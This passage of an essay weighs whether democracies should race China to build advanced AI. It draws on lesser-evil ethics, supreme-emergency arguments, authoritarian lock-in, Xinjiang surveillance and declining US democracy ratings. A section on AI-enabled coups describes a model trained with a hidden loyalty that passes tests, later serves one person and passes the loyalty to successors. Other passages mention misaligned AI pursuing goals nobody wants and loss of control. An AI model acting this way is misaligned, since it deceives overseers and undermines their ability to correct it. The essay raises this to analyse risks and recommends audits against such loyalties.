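The obvious objection to these inputs is that people make them up. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they justify that figure about as well as such figures can be justified. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes about that bad. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable compromise between these figures, but they are all opinions.

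Other modellers assume very different figures. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats 75% as the top of the range for full-speed development and also tries 25%. Below about 12%, the model no longer reproduces the race between AI companies that it was built to explain.

The values have even less support than the probabilities. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan admits that there is no evidence to guide the values the model assigns to a country's survival and to its control of AI. Gan's illustrative values make survival without control worth a fifth as much as survival with it, which amounts to a *V* of 0.2. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat by a rival as just as bad as catastrophe, which makes *V* zero, but concedes that this is unrealistic because states would probably rather be conquered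 by humans than destroyed by AIs. With niplav's figures included, *V* ranges from zero to almost 0.9, which is wide enough to justify either policy in the worked example.

This is a good reason not to believe any particular output, but it doesn't justify going back to arguing without numbers, which relies on the same guesses and leaves them unstated. When Bessent said that a Chinese lead was a bigger risk than AI safety, he was making a claim about how likely each disaster was and how bad it would be.

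One reader told niplav that the exercise was false precision and that ranking the possible futures from best to worst would be enough. In reply, niplav said that a ranking leaves out how likely each future is. It also leaves out how much better one is than another. Nearly everyone in this debate would rank control by a democracy above control by an authoritarian state, and both above catastrophe. That ranking is compatible with any *V* between 0 and 1, so people can agree on it and still disagree about whether to race. A supporter of racing who puts *V* at 0.8 has to argue that racing adds very little danger, while a supporter who admits that it adds a lot has to argue that life under the rival would be close to worthless.

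## Doing something dangerous because someone worse would do it

Even if racing has the better expected outcome, most people would hesitate, because a democracy that builds dangerous AI seems responsible for what that AI does in a way that it isn't for what its rival's AI does. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much this difference matters.

### How great the averted harm must be

In the usual test case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A passer-by can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Most people think she may throw the switch. Hardly anyone thinks she may throw it if the trolley is about to kill only one person, although one person would die either way.

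The usual explanation, which McMahan gives in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, is that the moral constraint against harming people is stronger than the constraint against letting them suffer an equal harm. Someone who harms an innocent person to protect others therefore has to prevent a harm that is "substantially greater". Nobody has a formula for how much greater. Most people accept killing one person to save five when the passer-by throws a switch, but many of them would not let her push the workman in front of the trolley to save the same number.

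A five-to-one ratio of harm averted to harm done is a high bar for racing to meet. In the worked example above, racing raised the chance of a catastrophe caused by the democracy's own AI from 5% to 27%, and cut the chance that the rival would reach advanced AI first from 50% to 10%. Even if every rival victory were as bad as extinction, the harm averted would be less than twice the harm done. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a policy can be much better in expected value and still fall well short of the usual threshold.

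McMahan also separates two requirements that lawyers often treat as one. An act is necessary if no better means would achieve the same aim, and proportionate if the good it does is great enough compared with the harm. He thinks a war that is likely to turn nuclear will probably be disproportionate, even if fighting it is the only way to achieve a just and important aim. The claim that only racing can stop China is about necessity, so even if it is true, racing could still be wrong because it is disproportionate.

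Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, disputes the common view that the passer-by may divert the trolley but doesn't have to. She regards such cases as rescues, and people ordinarily have a duty to rescue unless it would require too great a sacrifice or violate someone's rights. Lillehammer (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, defends the common view against her. If Frowe is right, it's hard to hold the moderate position that a democracy may race but doesn't have to. Once the averted harm was great enough to justify racing, the democracy would ordinarily have a duty to race.

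The trolley comparison is also too favourable to racing, because the passer-by only redirects a threat that already exists. Frances Kamm (2024) describes an unmanned missile heading for a large city and asks whether someone may turn it towards a country town, even if it would be wrong to stop it by killing people in some other way. If the rival's advanced AI is the missile, a democracy that builds its own is launching a second one, which might intercept the first but might also hit the city.

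### A risk to people who have no say

The workman on the side track is certain to die, whereas racing would only expose people to a chance of death. Ordinary morality lets people impose small risks on one another, as every driver does. But a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and some people in the industry put the risk much higher. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic and gave a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future.

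A defender of racing can reasonably reply that the people racing endangers are mostly the same people it is supposed to protect, whereas the workman gains nothing from his own death. McMahan says that the least controversial reason for harming someone is to spare that same person a greater harm, which is what a surgeon does in a risky operation. If racing reduced the total danger to each person on Earth, it wouldn't need to meet a threshold anywhere near five to one.

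Racing probably doesn't reduce the danger to each person, though. Someone in China already lives under the regime that racing is meant to hold off, and would probably still live under it if America won. That person would share fully in the added risk of catastrophe and get much less in return. Unlike a surgeon, a country that races also doesn't ask everyone it endangers for consent. Carlsmith thinks that no company should have the power to expose everyone alive to a danger like this. An elected government has a better claim to decide than a company, but only Americans vote in American elections, and they are about 4% of the world's population.

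### George and the keener chemist

Unlike a runaway trolley, a rival state has intentions. *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* argues that in a world of fully conscientious people, natural events could still force terrible choices, but nobody would ever have to do a lesser evil to stop someone else from doing a greater one. AI developers say they face exactly this second kind of choice, and they often justify building AI by saying that if they don't, someone worse will.

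Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this argument in his critique of utilitarianism in Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*. In the example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will continue its work regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably advance the research faster.

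In a second example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks a utilitarian must find it obvious that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams doubts that George should take the job. He thinks Jim may be right to shoot, but that this isn't obvious.

Williams rejects what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He thinks this leaves out the other agent. If Jim refuses, twenty people die because the captain wants them dead, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". Williams's objection is based on integrity. He argues that a person's life is built around certain commitments, and that utilitarianism requires him to abandon them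 whenever somebody else's plans change which action would have the best consequences. Williams doesn't rely on the distinction between acting and failing to act, which he considers too unclear to settle hard cases like these.

A democracy can lose something similar if it builds whatever its rival is about to build, because it has in effect let the rival choose its policy. Still, integrity is a better defence of George's refusal than of a government's. George and his family would suffer much of the harm from his refusal, whereas officials who refused to race would be risking other people's freedom.

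Williams admits that examples like his leave out some alternatives and ignore how the agent got into the situation. Both omissions matter for AI, because states can negotiate, which Jim can't, and they may have helped create the threat they are responding to.

### The consequentialist reply

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) takes seriously the weapons scientist's argument that someone else would do the job anyway. He notes that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could say the same. Most people would dismiss the excuse, but anyone who judges actions by their results would find it hard to refute.

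One response is to refuse to take part in evil, whatever anyone else does. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a line in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture about letting lies come into the world, but not through oneself. Glover objects that other people usually suffer so that the person who refuses can keep their hands clean. If Jim said he simply couldn't pull the trigger, Glover would think an admirable trait had too strong a hold on him. He would be less impressed if Jim said he had read an article by Williams and wanted to keep his integrity rather than save nineteen lives.

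Williams had anticipated the charge of squeamishness. He said that Jim's revulsion is more than an unpleasant experience because it expresses his belief that shooting the villager would be wrong. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false. Glover answers that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their moral identity. Someone revolted by animal experiments might decide, after thinking about medical research, that their first reaction was excessive. Glover also says that the Solzhenitsyn principle depends on the controversial doctrine that a harmful act is worse than an equally harmful omission.

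Glover seems right about Jim. But Glover doesn't conclude that George should take the job, because the argument that "someone else will do it" covers only the direct effect of George's choice. If George refuses, he might find useful research to do instead. A refusal on principle could also make weapons work slightly less respectable among scientists, and George could campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and then works as slowly as he dares, he may find it hard to keep that dishonesty from spreading to the rest of his life. Glover admits that these side effects won't always be decisive, especially for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

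Side effects probably matter more with AI. Williams thought George was too obscure for his decision to set a precedent, and Glover made an exception for people as famous as Bertrand Russell. The American government and the leading AI companies are much closer to Russell's level of fame than to George's. If one of them stopped and explained why, people across the field would hear about it within hours.

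Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, discussed pausing in an interview quoted beneath Carlsmith's post, speaking only for himself. He said that if a company wasn't sure whether its AI could or would take over the world, his decision about pausing would depend on what a pause could accomplish. It might create the political will for serious regulation or lead other companies to stop, but they might also laugh and carry on. He called this an inherently difficult political judgement.

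Glover was also interested in spirals, in which each person who does something makes others more likely to do it, as in a run on a currency. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) finds such a spiral in the argument that companies may mistreat digital minds to keep up in a technological race. If every company accepted the argument, they would intensify the competition they all feared, whereas they would have less to fear if they all rejected it. The paper doesn't treat this as a decisive objection, and it isn't one, since a single company can't decide for the rest. But each time someone acts on the belief that someone else will do it anyway, that belief can become more likely to be true.

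### Two laboratories instead of one

George's argument works because there is only one job. If he takes it, the keener chemist can't have it, and the laboratory does less harm. But a democracy that builds advanced AI adds a second project while the rival's continues. Even in the good future that Anthropic hopes for, Chinese companies get very powerful AI a year or two later. The democracy replaces the rival only if its lead lets it stop the rival's project, make it harmless, or negotiate an end to it.

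George would also work more slowly, and the older chemist wants him in the post because he lacks enthusiasm. A democracy that races promises to work faster than its rival, so it looks more like the other candidate than like George. Its defenders would say that it is also more careful, and that care matters more than speed. That could be true, but the argument then depends on how careful each side is, and racing tends to leave less time for care.

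AI also differs from a weapon such as nerve gas in that some of the danger doesn't depend on who builds it. A general decides whether nerve gas is used, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a badly aligned AI could pursue goals that no human wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that building AI carries several independent risks of catastrophe, and that solving alignment would remove only one of them. Even if every system did what its user intended, for example, competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions until humans no longer controlled their own institutions, and a democracy's actions alone could bring this about.

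The replacement argument applies better to individuals than to states. An engineer who joins an AI company probably takes a place that someone less cautious would have filled, and the scientists who built the first atomic bomb faced a similar choice. But a good reason to take the job isn't necessarily a good reason for the project to exist. Carlsmith distinguishes between the two. He joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, but he doesn't think the benefits of AI currently justify the risk of anyone, including Anthropic, building superintelligence. He wants governments and companies to hold back AI capabilities until people understand far better how to build such systems safely.

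### Supreme emergency

A government that wants to endanger innocent people may argue that the usual rules no longer apply. The classic discussion of this argument is Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer held that armies must never deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, and the country must have no other way to avert it. Walzer thought, with some hesitation, that Britain faced such an emergency when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and could hit back only by bombing German cities. He thought the emergency had passed by the time most of the bombs fell.

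Many philosophers think Walzer conceded too much. Primoratz calls the bombing campaign an "utterly indefensible and unmitigated atrocity", which no emergency could justify. Others had already treated the protection of civilians as almost absolute, and Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, gives the theologian Paul Ramsey as an example. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if supreme emergencies exist as Walzer describes them, every situation in which a country may justifiably go to war ought to be one, so the exception isn't really exceptional. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* asks whether an enemy could invoke the exception too, and what exactly has to be at stake.

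Racing differs from bombing Dresden because nobody who races intends to kill civilians, so someone might accept racing while rejecting Walzer's exception. His two tests are still useful, because people who defend racing often talk as though a supreme emergency had arrived.

Some of the harms they describe are clearly extreme enough to count as what Walzer called a supreme emergency. *The Free World Must Prevail* warns that the free world's survival is at stake, which would qualify if Aschenbrenner is right about what superintelligence would do. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI in the wrong hands could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy", and permanent tyranny over most of the world would surely qualify too. Losing a contest for power wouldn't qualify by itself. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) reports that Trump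 said in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". But great powers have lost their leading position before without a supreme emergency. A few months in which Chinese intelligence had the best hacking tools would be serious, but not comparable to a Nazi conquest of Europe.

Imminence is harder to establish. The feared event is the rival getting advanced AI first, and in December 2026 the democracy is ahead by some months, though advanced AI may well be imminent and many well-informed people now expect it within a year or two. In 1940, by contrast, the German army was on the Channel coast. A closer parallel with AI today would be a Britain that was winning and wanted to bomb cities in case it later began to lose.

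A defender of racing could reply that AI develops too fast for a country to wait until the danger is imminent. Walzer accepted a similar argument about striking first. He thought a state could attack before its enemy was about to, provided the enemy had shown an intent to injure, was actively preparing, and had created a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. China's AI programme might meet those conditions, though its intentions are disputed. However, Walzer applied this looser test only to attacks on the threatening state, and still required imminent danger to justify deliberate attacks on civilians. Racing endangers people who threaten nobody, so it's hard to see why the looser test should be enough.

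Nuclear deterrence is a better precedent for racing than the bombing of Germany. For decades democracies deterred a rival by threatening to kill millions of civilians, which also exposed the rest of the world to the risk of nuclear war. As Hendrickson recalls in *In Defense of Realism*, even Walzer, a philosopher with strict views about harming civilians, reluctantly approved, on the grounds that "we threaten to do evil in order not to do it". But deterrence succeeds when nobody uses the weapons, and apart from accidents, someone has to decide to launch them. A state racing to build advanced AI intends to use it, and could lose control of it without anyone deciding to give up control.

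Loss of control may also pass Walzer's tests more easily than a Chinese lead does. Amodei wrote in the same essay that autonomous misbehaviour by AI could, in extreme cases, threaten humanity, and in September he warned of serious danger from swarms of AI agents within a year. If he is right, the danger is extreme and close, and it comes from the systems the leading companies are building now. An argument from supreme emergency would then support drastic measures to slow those companies before it supported letting them race.

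## Whether authoritarian control of advanced AI would be worse

The fourth premise of the racing argument is that the rival's control of advanced AI would be much worse than a democracy's. Most people would rather live in a democracy than under the Chinese Communist Party, but that preference doesn't settle the premise, because the rival's control could be worse for its own citizens, for people in other countries, for the long-run future, or in the unlikely worst cases. A regime could be worse in some of these ways and not others. It might treat its own people brutally but leave foreigners alone, or it might give everyone a comfortable life for ten thousand years while preventing anyone from ever finding a better way to live.

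All four comparisons assume that the AI stays under the regime's control.

### Why dictatorships have tended not to last

The economist Bryan Caplan begins *The totalitarian threat* (2008) by noting that the governments of Russia, Germany, China and other countries killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. In extracts published as Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he says the best thing about such regimes is that the main ones didn't last very long. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is short-lived by nature or the world was just lucky.

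One reason to think authoritarian rule is short-lived by nature is that rulers depend on people who might refuse orders. Anthropic thinks this has historically limited how far such rule could reach. To silence a critic, a ruler needs people to notice what she said, look up her file, arrest her and guard her. Any of them might be lazy, take a bribe or be related to her. A ruler therefore has to keep a very large number of people paid, persuaded or frightened.

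Rulers also die, and their successors may not share their convictions. Caplan thinks a totalitarian state's survival depends mainly on managing succession. A regime could keep its future leaders loyal by shielding them from foreign ideas, but it would then fall dangerously behind freer countries. If it lets them learn from those countries, they may lose faith in the system. He concludes that the main technological danger is anything that helps solve this problem, and that the main political danger is movement towards world government, because a world state would have no freer countries to keep up with.

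### How AI could remove these limits

AI would probably replace the enforcers in stages. Informers and clerks could go first, because today's models can already read and sort messages. Machines that can arrest and guard people are harder to build, so a regime might depend on soldiers and police until quite late. Their refusal to obey can bring a government down, but better surveillance would help the regime find out which of them were disloyal.

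In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill explains how AI could also solve the succession problem. A ruler could write a constitution in as much detail as he likes, train an AI to understand and enforce it, and give that AI authority over the machines that police the country. He could store copies of the AI in several places so that nobody can easily destroy them all. As the working AIs learn and change, the original can be reloaded to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the American constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

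Alternatively, the ruler might stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate his personality closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

A regime wouldn't need all this on the day it got advanced AI. If it could secure itself for ten years, it could use that time to find ways to stay in power for another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He also expects AI to forecast events well enough to help rulers avoid many of the mistakes that used to topple them.

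Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is more sceptical. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, it points out that war, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought totalitarian states down, and it puts the chance below 1% using a highly simplified calculation. The lesser-evil argument depends on how much a rival's victory would raise the chance, which neither estimate measures. If an authoritarian state had just won a decisive lead in AI, both figures would presumably be far too low.

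A regime could also entrench itself without winning the race. MacAskill notes that a single country could lock in its system at home, and that outsiders might never be able to dislodge it if defence became much easier than attack. *How to make the future better* lists three ways to limit autocracy: prevent democracies from turning autocratic, make it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves with AI, and keep autocracies from dominating the world once advanced AI exists. Winning a race helps mainly with the third.

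### Surveillance in Xinjiang

The Chinese government has already used computers for repression on a large scale. In early 2018, the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a phone app that officials in Xinjiang, in north-west China, used to communicate with a surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The group enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer the app, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). By credible estimates, the authorities were then holding up to a million people in "political education" camps, most of them Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

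Officials used the app to record details such as a person's blood type, height and the colour of their car. The platform tracked people's phones, identity cards and vehicles. It sent officers to investigate anyone who used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to someone else, or left their home area without police permission. The authorities also treated people as suspicious if they often avoided using the front door or had any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

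The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported that, according to a leaked police bulletin, the platform produced 24,412 names in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of those people to camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two-thirds of the list. Some of the others had died or couldn't be found, and some students and government officials were "difficult to handle", according to the bulletin. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", but an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents told the journalists that they matched every official template he had seen. A separate leaked list, described in Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020), names more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated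 them and sent them for political education.

All this makes it hard to doubt that the Chinese government would use advanced AI for repression. But Xinjiang is much weaker evidence that machines can replace the people who enforce it. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit people regularly in their homes, and much of the information in the system came from these visits. One official lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could sustain so much labour for long, although they might later automate some of it.

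The software may also have been cruder than its reputation suggests, and people still made the arrests. One expert told ICIJ that the platform replaced human judgment with artificial intelligence, but Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to follow simple rules. If the driver of a car wasn't its registered owner, for example, the system prompted officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch had access only to the app, so it couldn't rule out that the central system used more sophisticated methods.

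The technology did make those people easier to control. The app scored officials on how well they did their tasks and logged their locations when they submitted information, and the same campaign detained officials the authorities thought disloyal. An enforcer who might have ignored a violation in 1970 would have taken a greater risk by doing so in 2017. AI could therefore weaken the old limit on repression long before robots replace police.

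Digital surveillance also reduced the economic damage done by repression. Under Mao, the state tied people to the places where they were registered and could detain anyone who strayed. This didn't require computers, but it made a market economy almost impossible. Human Rights Watch found that Xinjiang's checkpoints and databases let officials restore a Mao-era degree of control over chosen people while other workers moved about as the economy required. If tight control no longer slows a country's growth much, its rulers lose one of their better reasons to loosen it.

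### Beyond the rival's borders

Foreigners have less to fear from this kind of repression unless the regime can reach them, but some of it already crosses borders. According to ICIJ, the leaked bulletins list 4,341 people who had applied for visas or other documents at Chinese consulates, with instructions to arrest them as soon as they crossed the border. Another list contained 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality. Anthropic says China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

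These are serious harms, but they fall mostly on exiles and on people who already live under autocrats. The case that almost everyone would be worse off depends on China using AI to dominate other countries. Its treatment of people it regards as its own subjects, such as exiled Uyghurs, doesn't settle whether it would want to govern a country like Brazil.

### Reasons to think the gap is smaller

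The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that it would matter much who won the race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that if AI is an ordinary technology, like cars or electricity, a country that comes second can catch up. If it is extraordinary enough for the winner to take everything, it will also create so much wealth that today's political quarrels stop mattering. In his view, Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, but nobody could revolt against someone who controlled a superintelligence, so Xi would no longer have a reason to detain them. Any ruler who wasn't "actively a sadist" could let people enjoy themselves, and Alexander thinks Xi meets that low standard. He doesn't think the difference between Chinese and American control is large enough to justify lowering humanity's chance of survival.

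His argument applies best once the ruler is completely secure. Before then, a regime would have powerful new tools and good reason to fear both its own people and foreign attack. This period might last only a year or two, but if MacAskill is right about escape velocity, rulers could make irreversible choices during it.

A utilitarian who cares only about how well lives go can take Alexander's reasoning further. A secure regime could tolerate protests, since it could stop violent rebels with small drones and would not need to police opinions. AI planners could avoid disasters like Mao's Great Leap Forward. And if trillions of people eventually live across the galaxy, the persecuted minorities of the twenty-first century would be a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lived. On these assumptions, the average life under the Party might be fairly good.

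The point about minorities is ugly, because it implies that forced assimilation makes the future better by shrinking the minority. It also works only if rights and freedom have no value apart from their effect on welfare. Anyone who values them for their own sake will think the regime's future much worse, however comfortable its subjects are. And if trillions of future lives make Xinjiang look small, they also make any extra risk of extinction from racing matter far more.

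Even someone who cares only about welfare might strongly prefer a democracy to win. Moral views have changed greatly over the past few centuries, as people came to take seriously the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. More such changes may be needed, perhaps in how we treat digital minds, and they are more likely where people can argue openly. MacAskill makes a similar point about dictators, who can ignore opposing arguments. A pleasant future under authoritarian rule could therefore fall far short of what an open society might have achieved, assuming that society stayed open.

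Other critics accept the claims about Xinjiang but question how good an American victory would be. The United States also uses AI for war and espionage, and it has a very unequal distribution of wealth, so its victory might produce an oligarchy. How much this narrows the gap between the two outcomes depends on whether the winning democracy would remain one. But these critics predict what America would do with superintelligence from what it does today, just as people who point to Xinjiang do with China.

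### What a regime would do with nothing to fear

Whether that kind of prediction is reliable depends on why regimes repress people. Alexander assumes that the main reason is fear. The crackdown in Xinjiang did follow riots in 2009 that killed nearly 200 people, and a series of deadly attacks from 2013. But Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the behaviours the system looked for had no clear connection with terrorism. Under the camp manual that ICIJ obtained, inmates earned points for "ideological transformation", which suggests that preventing a revolt was not the only aim.

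Caplan argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. The rest was meant to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of the state, and since most people don't want to change, governments had to threaten them and carry out the threats. A regime with that ambition wouldn't give it up once its power was secure. It might even become more ambitious, because it would no longer have to worry about provoking people.

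With AI, a dictator could pursue the same goal without violence. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs with preferences chosen by their makers, and thinks people may eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then design his subjects to approve of him. He wouldn't need camps or surveillance, so Alexander would be right about the camps. Many people would still find this future horrifying, but someone who judges it only by how satisfied its inhabitants are would struggle to explain what is wrong with it.

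History offers some hope that repressive regimes soften. The politics blog Abandoned Footnotes describes a common pattern in communist dictatorships, in which a radical and highly repressive period gives way to one with less ideology and more concern for material comfort. Khrushchev followed Stalin, for example, and Deng followed Mao. But both changes came after the old leader died. If AI let a ruler live indefinitely, or enforced his programme after his death, it would remove what made softening possible. Earlier dictatorships are therefore a poor guide to one with advanced AI, and their record probably makes such a regime look less dangerous than it would be.

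The timing of any lock-in would also matter a great deal. China in 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, was very different from China in 1985, when Deng was opening up the economy, and repression has increased again under Xi, who scrapped presidential term limits in 2018. A technology that froze the country's politics would have preserved a very different authoritarian government at each of those moments, even though the same party ruled throughout.

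The word "authoritarian" covers even wider differences between countries. Caplan uses the historian Richard Pipes's definition of totalitarianism, which requires an all-embracing ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Modern China has several of these features but not a centrally commanded economy. Many other autocracies have no grand ideology, and their rulers mostly want to stay rich and in charge. Such a regime might be corrupt and stifling for its citizens, but it would have little reason to remake them. An argument for racing should therefore specify which regime would win and what it wants, because a general dislike of autocracy doesn't show that an autocracy's victory would be much worse.

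In the worst cases, one person's character could matter more than the type of regime. MacAskill thinks people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and so more likely to do things like torture their enemies for entertainment. A ruling committee might restrain such a person, at least for a while, but a dictator with an obedient AI would have nobody to restrain him.

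Even a small chance of this could matter a lot. On the earlier scale, where extinction is worth 0 and control by a democracy is worth 1, a 2% chance of a future worth −10 would lower the value of the rival's victory by about 0.2. This may be the strongest reason to think the rival's victory would be much worse, since it holds even if Alexander is right about every ruler who isn't a sadist. But it supports racing only if a sadist is more likely to end up in control when an authoritarian state wins than when a democracy does.

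## Whether control by a democracy would stay democratic

The scale used earlier gives control by a democracy a value of 1, which assumes that the winning country would still be a democracy. But an electorate can't operate advanced AI itself, so the people giving the system its instructions could be a company's executives, a president or a few generals.

### Who would be in charge

Private companies own the best American models, and voters influence those companies only indirectly, by electing politicians who pass laws, sign contracts and appoint regulators. Americans elect a House of Representatives every two years and a president every four, and AI could change enormously between elections. Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

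In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he most fears would use AI to seize power or tighten their hold on it, based on their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, ahead of undemocratic countries other than China that have large data centres, and AI companies come last.

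He wants to arm democracies with AI, but he still ranks them second because they might use it against their own citizens. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on the public, and AI tools might get round these because so few people are needed to operate them. He adds that some democracies are already letting the safeguards erode. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which sometimes attacks it.

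Amodei thinks AI companies are less dangerous than states because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what they would have to do to build an autocracy is illegal. But they have the models, the data centres and the expertise, and some could try to brainwash their millions of users. He suggests, for example, that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware. Amodei heads an AI company and so has an interest in ranking AI companies last, but the ranking seems reasonable while human soldiers take orders from the state, though less so if a company's models ran the army.

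### How a small group could take over

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI makes this easier.

One risk is that AI systems could replace the people whose loyalty a leader now needs. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election has to find soldiers who will clear the streets and officials who will carry out unlawful orders. The chance that they might refuse protects democracies, just as it limits dictators. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed the president personally, he would no longer need to persuade anyone to do them. Engineers could instead build the systems to obey the law, but someone would still have to decide what the systems do when the president and the courts disagree about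 what the law requires.

A senior person at an AI company could also give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally in every test and then act for him when an opportunity arises. If that model helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the army might eventually buy robots that secretly obey him. He wouldn't need to control the whole army, since some past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

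A few people could keep the best models for themselves. They would then have far more skilled help with strategy, hacking and weapons design than opponents who had older models or none. They might not need to break any laws at first, because they could use the models' advice to win elections, discredit critics and gradually weaken whoever might stop them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the best systems, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. Amodei worries that a drone army could have too few "fingers on the button", and suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee it. Racing makes these safeguards harder to put in place, because audits take time and the secrecy that keeps out Chinese spies can also exclude judges, journalists and members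 of Congress.

### American democracy in the ratings

The United States is entering this period with weaker checks on its president than it had a few years ago. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* brings together three sets of ratings:

| | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
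| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 90 | 84 | 81 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks specialists on each country to score features of its politics, such as press censorship or the independence of the courts. Usually five or more specialists score each feature, and the project combines their answers. Its uncertainty range for the American score in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, and even the top is far below the 2024 score. Of more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789, only 36 show a larger one-year fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

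The fall was steepest in the checks that matter most against an AI-enabled coup. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that V-Dem's measure of how well the legislature constrains the US president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, its lowest level in over a century. The measure for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Election scores didn't change, because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years. The United States now ranks 51st of 179 countries, and China is in the bottom tenth.

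Freedom House, an American non-profit, is less alarmed. According to its *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), outside analysts score political rights and civil liberties, and advisers and staff review the scores until they reach a consensus. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) still rates the United States as Free, with 81 points to China's 9. The American score has fallen by 12 points in two decades, under presidents of both parties, and is at its lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002.

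All of these ratings depend on judgment. People's judgments of a democracy can depend on who is running it, and experts have political opinions too. Between April 2024 and March 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share of Republicans who told Pew Research Center that American democracy was a good example to other countries rose from 17% to 38%. Among Democrats, it fell from 22% to 12%.

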